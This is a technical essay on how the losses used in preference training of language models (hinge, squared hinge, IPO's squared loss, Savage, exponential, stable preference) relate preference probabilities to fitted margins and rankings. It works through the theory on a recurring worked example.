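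Yi Lin proved in 2002 that, under suitable conditions, a support vector machine's output approaches this same two-valued function as data accumulate. Hérault and Grandvalet, in *Sparse Probabilistic Classifiers*, therefore find no theoretical argument for reading the scores as confidence. A curve fitted to the scores of an imperfectly trained model may still help somewhat, because the model's margins vary with how well it has learned each pair. But this variation depends on the network and the training procedure, and the hinge loss gives no reason to expect it to track η.

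Bartlett and Tewari (2007), in *Sparseness vs Estimating Conditional Probabilities*, connect the loss of information to sparseness, a property that people like in support vector machines, where the fit often depends on only a few of the training examples. They show that sparseness does not occur when the probabilities can be unambiguously estimated. The running example suggests why. Of 1,000 judgements on A and B, 47 favour B, and each pulls the margin down with a force of 1. At a margin of 1, each judgement for A can push up with any force from 0 to 1, so 47 of them are enough to balance the pull. The other 906 need not affect the fit, even though their number distinguishes a strong preference from a weak one.

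At a margin of 1, the hinge loss is 0 if y wins and 2 if it loses, twice the zero-one penalty for naming y. Its lowest expected loss, 2 · min(η, 1 − η), is the same tent-shaped curve at double the height. *An Embedding Framework for the Design and Analysis of Consistent Polyhedral Surrogates* calls this relation an embedding and studies it for piecewise-linear losses in general. The expected value of a loss with finitely many straight pieces always has a minimum at one of finitely many corners, so no such loss can have an invertible link.

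Bartlett, Jordan and McAuliffe (2006), in *Convexity, Classification, and Risk Bounds*, give a weaker standard that the hinge meets. A loss is classification-calibrated if minimising it always gives the margin the right sign. A convex f has this property exactly when it is differentiable at zero and its slope there is negative, and the hinge's slope at zero is −1. Every margin loss with an invertible link is also classification-calibrated, but the converse is false because the hinge is calibrated without having an invertible link.

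### The running example

The hinge's target is 1 for all three pairs, but the gap between A and C must equal the sum of the other two. If judges compare the pairs equally often, the fitted gap between A and B is 1, though the true gap is 3, and the fitted gap between B and C is 1, which is correct. The fitted gap between A and C is therefore 2. Each unit above the target for that pair adds only 0.018 to the expected loss, because only 1.8% of judgements favour C over A. Narrowing the gap between B and C instead would add 0.46 per unit.

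With β = 1 and the same reference policy as before, the trained policy writes A 66.5% of the time, B 24.5% and C 9.0%. With the true gaps, it would write A 93.6% of the time. Halving β doubles both learned gaps to 2, but no choice of β can make them uneven like the true gaps.

SLiC-HF's cross-entropy term doesn't recover the preference strengths. Suppose the target texts are A, B and C equally often, and the objective averages the hinge over the three pairs. The A–B and B–C gaps then both stay at exactly 1 for any cross-entropy weight λ up to about 0.6, because the minimum is at a corner of the hinge loss and a small cross-entropy gradient doesn't move it. With a larger λ, the B–C gap shrinks first because judges are most divided on that pair.

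### Whether the order survives

The hinge loss keeps the right order in the running example, but it can lose that order when preferences are milder. Suppose A, B and C have latent scores of 0.3, 0.1 and 0, so that judges prefer A to B 55% of the time, B to C 52.5% and A to C 57.4%. With equal numbers of comparisons for each pair, the hinge loss fits a gap of 1 between A and B and a gap of 0 between B and C. Lowering C's score to separate it from B would reduce the loss on that pair by 0.05 per unit but increase it by 0.43 per unit on A and C, whose gap is already 1. The Bradley–Terry model holds exactly here, so the logistic loss would recover the true gaps of 0.2 and 0.1.

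*On the Consistency of AUC Pairwise Optimization* (2012) proves more generally that minimising the hinge loss need not give the best ranking by AUC, even though the hinge is classification-calibrated. Each item is good or bad with some probability, and AUC is the probability that a randomly drawn good item outscores a randomly drawn bad one. Pairing a good item with a bad one produces comparisons that fit a Bradley–Terry model. Minimising the logistic or exponential loss does give the best ranking, as *Calibration-Aware Policy Optimization for Reasoning LLMs* (2026) notes in applying the result to language models.

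Outside the Bradley–Terry model, no convex loss on score differences always recovers the best ranking. *On the Consistency of Ranking Algorithms* (Duchi, Mackey and Jordan, 2010) defines the best ranking as the one that contradicts the fewest judgements, weighted by importance. Finding it is NP-hard in general, so a loss that can be minimised efficiently can't always find it unless P = NP. The paper proves that no convex loss always keeps the order even in a restricted set of cases where the best ranking is easy to find. In these cases, whenever the net majorities favour X over Y and Y over Z, the net majority for X over Z is at least as large as the other two added together.

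An example from their proof shows the conflict. Of 100 judgements, 25 prefer X to Y, 1 prefers Y to Z, 50 prefer X to Z and 24 prefer Z to X. The best ranking is X, Y, Z. The hinge loss puts X one point above both Y and Z, which tie. The logistic loss does worse, placing Z about 2.5 points above Y. The 25 unanimous judgements keep pushing X and Y apart, while the 74 divided ones hold X close to Z, so Y ends up at the bottom. The hinge loss makes a smaller error because it stops pushing X and Y apart once the gap reaches 1.

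The hinge loss can also reverse the order of two responses. In the earlier example, P beats Q and R 55% of the time, Q beats R 95% of the time, and the loss ties P with Q. Suppose we add a response S that loses to P 55% of the time and to Q and R 95% of the time. If every pair is compared equally often, the loss now scores P one point below Q, even though P beats every other response more often than not.

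In *The asymptotics of ranking algorithms*, Duchi, Mackey and Jordan (2012) propose to fix this by pooling judgements before applying the loss. For each pair, they subtract the number of minority judgements from the number of majority judgements and apply f only in the majority's direction, weighted by the difference. Any convex, non-increasing f with a negative slope at zero then recovers the right order, provided the majorities contain no cycle. For X, Y and Z, the weights become 25, 1 and 26, and the hinge reaches zero loss with gaps of 1 and 1. The logistic loss would also recover the order, but its gaps would grow without limit because pooling has removed the minority judgements.

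Pooling requires several judgements of the same pair, and preference datasets for language models rarely contain them. In a web-search experiment, Duchi and colleagues found that a related pooling method did worse than the ordinary logistic loss when it combined few judgements at a time and better when it combined many.

### When only the ranking matters

A developer who generates several answers and keeps the highest-scoring one doesn't need preference strength. *Optimal Proxy Loss for Classification* makes the same point about classifiers, arguing that the hinge is reasonable for classification because it gets the sign right, even though it is not a proper scoring rule. The hinge also gives zero gradient on a comparison whose winner already leads by at least 1, so further training acts only on comparisons that the model gets wrong or gets right by less than 1.

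Random labelling errors also leave the hinge's target for a pair unchanged as long as the flip rate is below one half, because η stays on the same side of one half. Im and Li (2025), in *How Well Can Preference Optimization Generalize Under Noisy Feedback?*, prove a related guarantee for a finite number of training steps. When the data are well separated and plentiful, the error rate stays near zero even as the share of flipped labels approaches one half. But their error rate measures only whether the margin is positive, and the guarantee also covers DPO and IPO, so it is no reason to prefer the hinge to them.

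These advantages hold for ranking but not for training a policy directly, where the margin determines how far the odds move. With the simplified hinge and β = 0.1, the loss is lowest at a 22,000-fold change in the odds, whether 51% or 99% of judges agree. Small margins don't guarantee good outputs either. *Harnessing Preference Optimisation in Protein LMs for Hit Maturation in Cell Therapy* (Janocha, Ling and colleagues, 2024) found that hinge-trained protein models kept very small margins but often generated trivial sequences.

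### The squared hinge

Squaring the hinge restores the missing information. The loss max(0, 1 − v)², which Tang and colleagues call the truncated quadratic, is still zero once the winner leads by 1, but its slope now fades gradually as the margin approaches that point. Between −1 and 1 the expected loss is η(1 − v)² + (1 − η)(1 + v)². Setting its derivative to zero gives

v = 2η − 1, so η = (1 + v)/2.

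| Preference probability η | Logistic margin | Hinge margin | Squared-hinge margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.51 | 0.04 | 1 | 0.02 |
| 0.731 | 1.00 | 1 | 0.46 |
| 0.953 | 3.00 | 1 | 0.91 |
| 0.99 | 4.60 | 1 | 0.98 |

Agarwal and colleagues therefore list the squared hinge among the proper losses, though they note that it is curved only below a margin of 1. In the example with latent scores of 0.3, 0.1 and 0, where the hinge gave B and C the same score, the squared hinge fits gaps of about 0.10 and 0.05, which are half the true gaps and in the right proportion.

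It does less well on the original running example. The targets are 0.91 for A over B, 0.46 for B over C and 0.96 for A over C. The first two don't sum to the third, so the fitted gaps can't match all three. The fitted gaps are 0.86 between A and B and 0.42 between B and C, which convert back to probabilities of 0.93 and 0.71, close to the true 0.953 and 0.731. But the gap between A and C is then 1.29, which is outside the range where the formula works and would convert to a "probability" of 1.14.

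## The squared loss in IPO, which recovers the average win rate

The plain squared loss, f(v) = (v − 1)², falls to zero at a margin of 1 and rises again beyond it, whereas the squared hinge stays at zero. A winner that leads by 3 therefore adds as much to the squared loss as one that trails by 1. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues use this loss in identity preference optimisation (IPO), which they designed as an alternative to DPO's log-odds scale.

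### The Brier score in another form

For one pair with preference probability η, the expected loss is

η(v − 1)² + (1 − η)(v + 1)² = (v − (2η − 1))² + 4η(1 − η).

*Calibrated Surrogate Losses for Adversarially Robust Classification* (2020) gives the same decomposition for classifiers. Only the first term depends on the margin, so the best margin is 2η − 1, as for the squared hinge.

Let q = (1 + v)/2. Then (v − 1)² = 4(1 − q)² and (v + 1)² = 4q², so the expected loss is four times the expected Brier score of the report q. The loss is therefore strictly proper for η.

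Because the link is a straight line, equal changes in η produce equal changes in the margin. Raising η from 0.98 to 0.99 adds 0.02, and raising it from 0.50 to 0.67 adds 0.34. Under the logistic loss, the two steps add about the same amount.

The linear relationship between margin and win rate also makes labelling errors easier to correct. If raters flip a random share e of the labels, the best margin becomes (1 − 2e)(2η − 1). Every margin shrinks by the same factor, which is 0.96 for a 2% flip rate. A smaller β can undo this. The same flips would shrink the logistic targets for the running example unevenly, from 3, 1 and 4 to 2.66, 0.95 and 3.25.

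### One score per response

*Dynamics to decision* (2026) proves that minimising the Brier score recovers the true probability for every input if the model can represent those probabilities. A model with one score per response usually can't. In the running example, the pairwise targets conflict as they did for the squared hinge.

The squared loss resolves the conflict in a way that one can write down exactly. Suppose the data collector draws both responses in each comparison independently from the comparison distribution μ. Up to a constant, training then minimises the average over pairs of

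(s(y) − s(y′) − (2η − 1))².

Let p(y) be the average win rate of y, and let s̄ be the average score, both taken over μ. Setting the derivative with respect to s(y) to zero gives

s(y) − s̄ = 2p(y) − 1, and so s(y) − s(y′) = 2(p(y) − p(y′)).

The fitted gap between two responses is twice the gap between their average win rates. Tang and colleagues point out that this requires no assumption about the preferences, so it holds even if they don't follow the Bradley–Terry model.

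When A, B and C are equally common, the results are as follows. (The average win rate counts a response as beating a copy of itself half the time.)

| Response | Latent score | Average win rate | Fitted score, with C at 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 0.812 | 1.10 |
| B | 1 | 0.426 | 0.33 |
| C | 0 | 0.262 | 0 |

The fitted gaps are 0.77 between A and B and 0.33 between B and C, a ratio of 2.35 to 1, whereas the true ratio is 3 to 1. Converting the fitted margins back into probabilities gives 0.885 for A over B (the true value is 0.953) and 0.664 for B over C (the true value is 0.731). For A over C it gives 1.05, which isn't a valid probability. So the squared loss recovers each response's average win rate exactly, but it only approximates the probabilities for individual pairs.

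With β = 1 and a reference policy that produces A, B and C equally often, the trained policy produces A 55.7% of the time. A smaller β corrects most of the difference from the latent scores. With β = 0.257, the policy favours A over B by the correct factor of 20, and it produces C 1.3% of the time instead of the 1.7% that the latent scores imply.

### The Ψ objective

Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues did not start from the Brier score. They started by asking what a policy should maximise, and proposed a family of objectives that they call Ψ-preference optimisation:

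(average of Ψ(η(y, y′)) for y drawn from π and y′ drawn from μ) − τ · KL(π, π_ref).

Here η(y, y′) is the preference probability for the pair, Ψ is any non-decreasing function, and τ is the weight of the KL penalty. Let g(y) be the average of Ψ(η(y, y′)) over opponents y′ drawn from μ. The objective is KL-penalised reward maximisation with g as the reward, so the optimal policy is proportional to π_ref(y) · exp(g(y)/τ).

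The choice of Ψ determines what counts as strength. If Ψ is the log-odds and the Bradley–Terry model holds, g(y) is the latent score of y minus the average latent score of its opponents. That average is the same for every response, so neither it nor μ affects the policy. If Ψ is the identity, g(y) is the average win rate p(y), and μ does affect the policy.

Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues chose the identity because it is bounded. Average win rates lie between 0 and 1, so training can't multiply the odds between two responses by more than exp(1/τ), even when preferences are deterministic. Many other functions are also bounded, but the identity is the most natural of them.

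Zhang and Ranganath (2025), in *Preference learning made easy*, offer a more principled case for win rates. They set two requirements for any measure of how well a language model satisfies preferences. With a single prompt, response and opponent, the measure must rise with η. With several, it must weight each by how often it occurs. They prove that only averages of h(η), where h is strictly increasing, meet both requirements. This rules out some popular measures, such as how often a model correctly ranks the pairs in a fixed dataset. But h can be the log-odds, as in DPO, or the identity, as in IPO, so both targets meet the requirements.

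If the Bradley–Terry model holds and there is no KL penalty, the choice of h makes no difference, because always giving the best response maximises the objective for every h. The choice matters when there is a KL penalty or the preferences don't fit the Bradley–Terry model.

In the earlier four-response example, the first response beats the second 99% of the time, and DPO favoured the first over the fourth. When all four are equally common, both objectives instead favour the fourth, which has the higher average log-odds (0.82 against 0.60) and the higher average win rate (0.69 against 0.50). If the second response becomes more common and the other three share the remainder equally, the first overtakes the fourth in average log-odds once the second makes up more than 30% of μ, but doesn't overtake it in average win rate until the second makes up more than 58%. One lopsided pair can therefore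 shift the average log-odds more easily than the average win rate.

Zhang and Ranganath also trained a 2.8-billion-parameter model by reinforcement learning on several of these objectives, using two datasets and four weights for the KL penalty. A judge model supplied the preferences. When training used the judge's exact probabilities, the identity did clearly better than the log-odds. At the best penalty weight for each, the identity's win rates over the starting model were 68.4% and 66.7% on the two datasets, compared with 55.1% and 53.7% for the log-odds. When training used estimated probabilities, neither was consistently ahead. Zhang and Ranganath conclude that no h was best throughout, and that success in optimising the objective predicted the final win rate better than the choice of objective did. Their results are some evidence for the identity, but IPO does not train by reinforcement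 learning on the objective itself.

### From the objective to a loss on labels

Maximising the average win rate directly would require an estimate of p(y) for every response, followed by reinforcement learning. IPO avoids both steps. For any policy π, define the log-ratio gap

h(y, y′) = log(π(y)/π_ref(y)) − log(π(y′)/π_ref(y′)).

The optimal policy satisfies h(y, y′) = (p(y) − p(y′))/τ for every pair. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues turn these equations into a regression by minimising the average of

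(h(y, y′) − (p(y) − p(y′))/τ)²

over pairs drawn from μ. They prove that the optimal policy is the only minimiser if μ and π_ref cover the same responses. Coverage is essential. Suppose the reference policy produces three responses but the comparisons include only two of them. The loss then fixes the ratio between those two and leaves the probability of the third completely undetermined.

The data don't contain the average win rates in this regression, only a label I for each comparison, which is 1 if y wins and 0 if y′ wins. IPO therefore replaces p(y) − p(y′) with I. This seems wrong, because the average of I for a given pair is η, not the difference in average win rates. For A and B, with the three responses equally common, η is 0.953 and the difference is 0.385.

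The replacement works because h is a difference between two terms, one for each response: h(y, y′) = u(y) − u(y′), where u(y) = log(π(y)/π_ref(y)). Expanding either square gives h², a cross term and a constant. Since h² is the same in both, we only need to compare the cross terms.

With the label, the cross term contains the average of u(y)I minus the average of u(y′)I. For a fixed y, averaging I over its opponents gives p(y). For a fixed y′, it gives 1 − p(y′), the rate at which opponents beat y′. Since y and y′ have the same distribution, the difference is the average of

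u(y) · (2p(y) − 1).

With the true win rates, the cross term contains the average of (u(y) − u(y′))(p(y) − p(y′)). Expanding the product gives the same expression, because the average win rates have a mean of one half. The two losses therefore differ only by a constant that doesn't depend on the policy, so one label per comparison is enough. The scores are shared across comparisons, so the regression recovers the average win rates by averaging over many labels.

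One step remains. Each recorded comparison can enter the loss twice, once with the winner listed first and I = 1, and once with the loser listed first and I = 0. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues use both orders to reduce variance. If h now stands for the winner's log-ratio gap over the loser, the average of the two terms is

½[(h − 1/τ)² + h²] = (h − 1/(2τ))² + constant.

This is the loss that developers implement. Its target, 1/(2τ), is the midpoint between the targets for the two orders of a response pair, 1/τ and 0. Setting v = 2τh turns the loss into a multiple of (v − 1)², so τ in IPO corresponds to β/2 in the notation of Tang and colleagues.

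Zhang and Ranganath note that the IPO loss has the same optimum as the objective it came from, but that a lower loss need not mean a higher win rate before training reaches that optimum. For example, an update could improve the margins in the data while moving probability to poor responses that the data don't contain. They therefore advise choosing between saved versions of a model by win rate instead of by loss.

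### When the pairs are not independent draws

The proof also assumes that the two responses in a comparison are independent draws from the same distribution. Zhang and Ranganath report that the two responses often come from the same distribution in open preference datasets. When they don't, the squared loss still has a solution, but it is no longer the simple average win rate.

Statisticians were fitting scores to pairwise comparisons by least squares before language models made use of the method. *Statistical ranking and combinatorial Hodge theory* (2008) shows that this fit gives the Borda count when the comparisons are complete and equally weighted. *HodgeRank with Information Maximization for Crowdsourced Pairwise Ranking Aggregation* (2017) describes it as an extension of the Borda count to incomplete and unbalanced data. In *Ranking Reasoning LLMs under Test-Time Scaling* (2026), the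 fit weights each pair by its number of comparisons, and the scores solve a set of linear equations determined by which pairs were compared.

Suppose judges compare A with B and B with C equally often, but never A with C. Raw win rates then understate B relative to C, because B faces A half the time and C faces only B. The rates are 0.953 for A, 0.389 for B and 0.269 for C, so the gap between A and B is 4.7 times the gap between B and C. The squared loss accounts for the strength of the opponents and fits both observed pairs exactly, with gaps of 0.905 and 0.462, a ratio of 1.96 to 1.

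### Strength depends on the opponents

Even when the draws are independent, the fitted gaps change with μ while every preference probability stays the same.

| Share of A, B, C in the comparisons | Gap A–B | Gap B–C | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| One third each | 0.77 | 0.33 | 2.35 |
| 10%, 10%, 80% | 0.58 | 0.42 | 1.38 |
| 80%, 10%, 10% | 0.86 | 0.14 | 6.20 |
| Latent scores, for comparison | 3 | 1 | 3.00 |

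When most comparisons are against C, A and B both win most of theirs, which reveals little about the difference between them. When most are against A, B and C both lose nearly all of theirs, and the gap between them almost disappears. Across all possible distributions, the ratio ranges from about 1.1 to 15.4.

No choice of τ can correct this. Suppose a developer sets τ so that the policy favours A over B by the right factor of 20. Based on the latent scores, the policy should favour B over C by a factor of 2.7, but the actual factor is 3.6 with equal shares and 8.8 when C makes up 80%.

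The dependence is much weaker for mild preferences. With latent scores of 0.3, 0.1 and 0, the true ratio is 2 to 1, and the squared loss gives 2.00 with equal shares and 1.99 when C makes up 80%. Probabilities are nearly proportional to latent gaps close to an even split, so it hardly matters whether a loss averages probabilities or gaps. Tang and colleagues similarly point out that, during training, every smooth loss in their family behaves like the squared loss with a rescaled β near the reference policy, and DPO with a given β behaves like IPO with half that β. The losses therefore differ by more than the scale of β only as margins grow.

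*How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment* (Chen, He and colleagues, 2026) shows when μ can change the order of responses as well as the gaps between them. It can't change the order if preferences are strongly transitive, meaning that when A beats B and B beats C, A beats C at least as often as A beats B and at least as often as B beats C. Bradley–Terry and Thurstone preferences both satisfy this, so IPO always ranks A, B and C correctly in the running example.

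Without strong transitivity, no fixed comparison distribution μ guarantees that IPO ranks first a response that beats each of the others more than half the time. Chen and colleagues construct a counterexample for every μ. In the earlier example, P beats Q and R 55% of the time, and Q beats R 95% of the time. IPO ranks P first only if R makes up less than one ninth of the comparisons. Above that share, Q's frequent wins over R outweigh its losses to P. With equal shares, IPO puts Q 0.20 above P, so the squared loss makes the same error here as the logistic loss.

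Chen and colleagues also show that there is always some μ under which such a winner ranks first, for example one that samples the winner almost every time. This is of limited help in practice, because a developer who knew the winner wouldn't need the comparisons.

The effect can compound when developers train in rounds and use the current policy to generate the next comparisons. Chen and colleagues model this process and prove that the policy collapses onto the best response if the reference policy is also replaced each round and the preferences satisfy a slightly stricter form of strong transitivity. In the running example with β = 1, the first round gives A a share of 55.7%. Drawing the second round's comparisons from that policy raises the share only to 56.2% if the reference policy stays fixed, but to 76.0% if the trained policy becomes the new reference. They find similar behaviour in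 DPO, so the problem isn't specific to the squared loss.

Dependence on μ is reasonable if μ represents the answers users would otherwise receive, because the average win rate against those answers is a sensible thing to maximise. Often, however, μ is just whatever mix of models produced the dataset. One can then infer little about the strength of a preference from a gap of 0.4 without also knowing which answers μ contains.

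### Does IPO give every pair the same target?

Rho (2025) makes a different criticism in *Margin Adaptive DPO*, that IPO sets "a single, uniform target margin of 1/2 for every preference pair". (Rho's scale is half the one used here, so the target here is v = 1.) According to Rho, this exaggerates weak preferences and suppresses strong ones, whereas DPO is meant to match the true margin. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) also describes IPO as having one specific target margin.

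The complaint is correct for a single label but not for the expected loss. The loss on one comparison is (v − 1)², which contains no information about how many other people would have agreed. The expected loss for a pair is lowest at v = 2η − 1, where η is the fraction of people who prefer y. If 55 of 100 people prefer y, their judgements pull the margin towards 1 and the other 45 pull it towards −1, so the loss is lowest at a margin of 0.10. If 99 of them prefer y, it is lowest at 0.98.

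Most pairs in preference datasets have only one label, however, and the complaint does apply to them. If a 55% pair and a 99% pair each receive one judgement, and the more popular response wins both times, the loss pushes both pairs equally towards a margin of 1. With τ = 0.1, a model that fits these labels exactly multiplies the reference policy's odds by 148 in both cases. The best factors would be 1.6 for the 55% pair and 134 for the 99% pair.

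A network can do better only by treating similar comparisons alike. Suppose 1,000 different pairs all have η = 0.55 and one label each. A network that memorises the labels gives each pair its own label's target, which is a margin of 1 for about 550 pairs and −1 for about 450. A network that can't tell the pairs apart gives them all the average of those same targets, which is close to the correct margin of 0.10.

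DPO has the same difficulty, and Rho's contrast is between DPO's expected loss and IPO's loss on a single label. *GaugeVLM* (2026), a paper on training vision-language models, proves that when every label goes to the response that always wins, the logistic loss does not depend on the true margins. If the total margin over all pairs is fixed, dividing it equally among them minimizes the loss. So the logistic loss can't distinguish strong from weak preferences in such data either.

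To address this, Rho first trains a reward model, uses it to estimate each pair's margin, and then reweights the DPO loss. The reward model can estimate preference strength, which a single label doesn't reveal, by pooling information from similar comparisons. In tests on summarizing Reddit posts with a 7-billion-parameter model, the method outperformed DPO, IPO and an adaptive version of DPO. But the reweighting is designed to enlarge small margins and shrink large ones, so the method may produce better summaries without measuring preference strength more accurately.

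### Margins beyond the target

The squared loss also penalises a winner's margin over the loser when it is too large. Tang and colleagues compare how different losses affect a margin that is already large. The logistic loss keeps increasing it with a shrinking gradient, the hinge and squared hinge losses leave it unchanged, and the squared loss reduces it.

In the running example, the fitted margin of A over C is 1.10, so every judgement that A is better than C pushes their scores closer together, even though the model already scores A higher. This seems counterproductive if the aim is only to rank responses correctly. The margin of A over C can't shrink unless another margin does too, so the margin of A over B falls to 0.77, below its target of 0.905, and the margin of B over C falls to 0.33, below its target of 0.462.

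Unlike the squared loss, the squared hinge doesn't penalise gaps that overshoot the target, so its fitted gaps are larger and its scores are not average win rates. The squared loss therefore depends on its penalty for overshooting to recover the average win rate exactly.

Under the squared loss, a mislabelled pair's influence also grows in proportion to the model's distance from the pair's target. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* credits IPO with limiting the influence of such pairs, but IPO bounds only the target. If the model correctly puts one response 1 point ahead and a rater mistakenly records the other as the winner, the squared loss has a slope of 4, twice its slope at a margin of zero. The logistic loss has a slope of 0.73 at the same point, and its slope never exceeds 1 however far the model is from the label.

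## The Savage and exponential losses, which show that the link sets the target

IPO's squared loss differs from DPO's logistic loss in both its scoring rule and its link. The scoring rule determines the penalty for an error in a reported probability. IPO uses the Brier score and DPO uses the log score. The link turns the probability η into a margin, which is 2η − 1 for IPO and the log-odds for DPO. Comparing only these two losses can't show which effects come from the scoring rule and which come from the link. Some less common losses combine scoring rules and links differently, and they show that the link alone determines what the margin measures for a single pair.

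### A squared error with an unbounded margin

Tang and colleagues list the Savage loss, f(v) = 1/(1 + e^v)², among the classification losses that had no counterpart in preference training. It equals (1 − σ(v))². If q = σ(v), then f(v) = (1 − q)² and f(−v) = q², so the expected loss is

η(1 − q)² + (1 − η)q².

This is the expected Brier score, which is lowest at q = η. The best margin is therefore log(η/(1 − η)), the same as for the logistic loss, and it grows without limit as η approaches 1. So IPO's bounded target comes from its linear link, not from squaring the error.

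In the running example, the Savage loss recovers the true gaps of 3, 1 and 4 exactly, however often each pair appears. IPO uses the same scoring rule but compresses the gaps unevenly, and one of its margins converts to a "probability" above 1. *Loss Functions for Binary Class Probability Estimation and Classification* (Buja, Stuetzle and Shen, 2005) had already noted that squared error with a linear link often gives estimates outside the range from 0 to 1, and suggested a logistic link instead.

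Masnadi-Shirazi and Vasconcelos (2008), in *On the Design of Loss Functions for Classification*, derived the Savage loss from a general recipe. Choosing a loss fixes both the link and the curve C(η) of lowest expected losses. They work in the other direction and choose C and the link separately, requiring only that both treat the two outcomes symmetrically. The loss is then

f(v) = C(q) + (1 − q)C′(q),

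where q is the probability that the link assigns to the margin v. For the Brier score, C(q) = q(1 − q), and the formula gives (1 − q)² for any link. Their own version used half the log-odds as the link, which makes the loss 1/(1 + e^(2v))². Tang and colleagues drop the 2, and this doubles the target.

The Savage loss isn't convex, and it levels off at 1 when the winner scores far below the loser, so a mislabelled comparison has little influence. At a margin of −5, the size of its slope is 0.013, against 0.993 for the logistic loss. Masnadi-Shirazi and Vasconcelos wanted this robustness, and their boosting algorithm generally handled contaminated data better than two older boosting algorithms. But a correctly labelled comparison that the model gets badly wrong has equally little influence. Direct training on a policy starts every margin at zero, where the slope is half the logistic loss's,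 so the flat region matters only if a margin later becomes strongly negative.

### The exponential loss and half the log-odds

The exponential loss, f(v) = e^(−v), comes from AdaBoost, an algorithm that combines many weak classifiers into a strong one. Its expected value is ηe^(−v) + (1 − η)e^v. Setting the slope to zero gives e^(2v) = η/(1 − η), so

v = ½ log(η/(1 − η)).

The fitted gaps in the running example are 1.5, 0.5 and 2. They are in the right proportions, and halving β gives the same policy as the true gaps. But applying σ directly to the fitted margin of A over B gives a probability of 0.818, while the correct conversion, σ(2v), gives 0.953.

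Buja and colleagues used this conversion to express the exponential loss as a penalty on probabilities. The penalty for a reported probability q is √((1 − q)/q) if the event happens and √(q/(1 − q)) if it doesn't. This scoring rule is strictly proper, but it differs from the Brier and log scores. The exponential and logistic losses therefore have different scoring rules even though their links are nearly the same. The Savage and squared losses share a scoring rule but have different links.

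### The stable preference loss

*A Principled Loss Function for Direct Language Model Alignment* (Tan, 2025) proposes a loss that reaches its minimum at a finite value of v. Its main term, f(v) = −v·e^(−v), has slope (v − 1)e^(−v), so it is lowest at v = 1 and then rises slowly towards zero.

The expected loss for a pair is −ηv·e^(−v) + (1 − η)v·e^v. Its slope is zero when

η(1 − v)e^(−v) = (1 − η)(1 + v)e^v,

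and dividing and taking logarithms gives

log(η/(1 − η)) = 2v + log((1 + v)/(1 − v)).

The right-hand side rises steadily from 0 to infinity as v goes from 0 to 1. Each η between one half and 1 therefore has its own best margin below 1, and we can recover η exactly from that margin. When η is near one half, the margin is about a quarter of the log-odds.

With equal numbers of comparisons for each pair, the fitted gaps in the running example are 0.64 between A and B and 0.23 between B and C, a ratio of 2.8 to 1. These gaps convert back to probabilities of 0.944 and 0.717, and the gap of 0.87 between A and C converts to 0.988. The true probabilities are 0.953, 0.731 and 0.982, so this bounded link is much more accurate here than IPO's linear one.

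The loss is better than Tan's argument for it. When some judges dissent, DPO's expected loss is lowest when the margin equals the log-odds of the preference, which equal the reward difference under the Bradley–Terry model. This agrees with DPO's derivation, which sets the margin equal to a finite reward difference. Tan argues that DPO contradicts this derivation because its loss keeps falling as the margin grows, but that is true of the loss on a single label, not of the expected loss.

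Tan also calculates that DPO's gradient with respect to the losing response's probability can explode as that probability approaches zero, and says that the factor e^(−v) prevents this. But e^(−v) is proportional to the losing response's probability raised to the power β, so for β below 1 the new gradient explodes too. With respect to log-probabilities, neither gradient explodes in this limit. The new loss is much less stable than DPO's when the model ranks a pair wrongly, since its slope has a magnitude of about 890 at a margin of −5.

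The full loss also has a second term, which acts only on the losing response. This term is lowest when training has cut that response's probability to e^(−1/α) of its reference value, where α is a chosen constant. Each response in a disputed pair sometimes loses, so the term pulls both probabilities down, and it pulls harder on the response that loses more often. The formula for η is exact only without this term.

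### The margins side by side

| Loss | Scoring rule | η = 0.6 | η = 0.8 | η = 0.95 | η = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic | Log | 0.41 | 1.39 | 2.94 | Infinite |
| Savage | Brier | 0.41 | 1.39 | 2.94 | Infinite |
| Exponential | Boosting | 0.20 | 0.69 | 1.47 | Infinite |
| Squared | Brier | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.90 | 1 |
| Squared hinge | Brier, for margins up to 1 | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.90 | 1 or more |
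| Stable preference, main term | Its own | 0.10 | 0.34 | 0.67 | 1 |
| Hinge | Zero-one | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 or more |

The exponential and squared losses have almost the same best margin at a preference probability of 0.6 and diverge only for strong preferences. A developer whose data contain mostly weak preferences would therefore see little difference between them.

### What the scoring rule does

The choice among strictly proper scoring rules matters when a model can't fit every pair and has to compromise.

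For any proper loss, the extra expected loss from reporting q instead of η is a Bregman divergence. It equals the vertical distance at η between the curve of lowest expected losses and the tangent to that curve at q. This distance is (q − η)² for the Brier score and the KL divergence for the log score. Conversely, every concave curve defines a proper loss in this way. Masnadi-Shirazi and Vasconcelos recount Savage's result that, up to scale, only the quadratic curve of the Brier score makes the extra loss depend solely on the difference between η and q.

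Buja and colleagues describe the same family in terms of decisions. Suppose someone only needs to know whether η exceeds a cutoff c. A simple loss assigns a penalty of 1 − c for a report below c when the event happens and c for a report above c when it doesn't. Every proper loss is a weighted mixture of these simple losses over different cutoffs, and the weights show which distinctions it emphasizes. A cutoff of 0.5 only distinguishes which response is preferred, while a cutoff of 0.95 separates strong preferences from overwhelming ones.

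These are the same weights that set the slope of a proper loss. The weight is constant for the Brier score and 1/(q(1 − q)) for the log score. The boosting score's weight is proportional to the log score's weight raised to the power 1.5, so a small error about A over C adds 37 times as much loss as an equal error about B over C, compared with 11 times under the log score. Buja and colleagues find this reliance on extreme probabilities troubling and suspect that boosting succeeds despite its loss.

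The link also affects the compromise in preference training, because the model adjusts margins rather than probabilities. The slope of the expected loss with respect to v is always (q − η) times a multiplier that is the same at v and −v. (*An Analysis of Loss Functions for Binary Classification and Regression* (2023) similarly characterises margin losses as reweighted versions of the log-likelihood's slope.) The multiplier is constant for the logistic and squared losses, in which case statisticians call the link canonical. For lopsided pairs, the multiplier is small under the Savage loss, where it equals 2q(1 − q), and large under the exponential loss, where it equals 1/√(q(1 − q)).

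The effect appears in the example with P, Q and R, which no Bradley–Terry model can fit. These are the fitted probabilities when each pair has the same number of comparisons:

| Loss | Q over P | P over R | Q over R |
|---|---|---|---|
| True value | 0.45 | 0.55 | 0.95 |
| Savage | 0.58 | 0.70 | 0.77 |
| Squared | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.80 |
| Logistic | 0.61 | 0.71 | 0.79 |
| Exponential | 0.63 | 0.71 | 0.81 |

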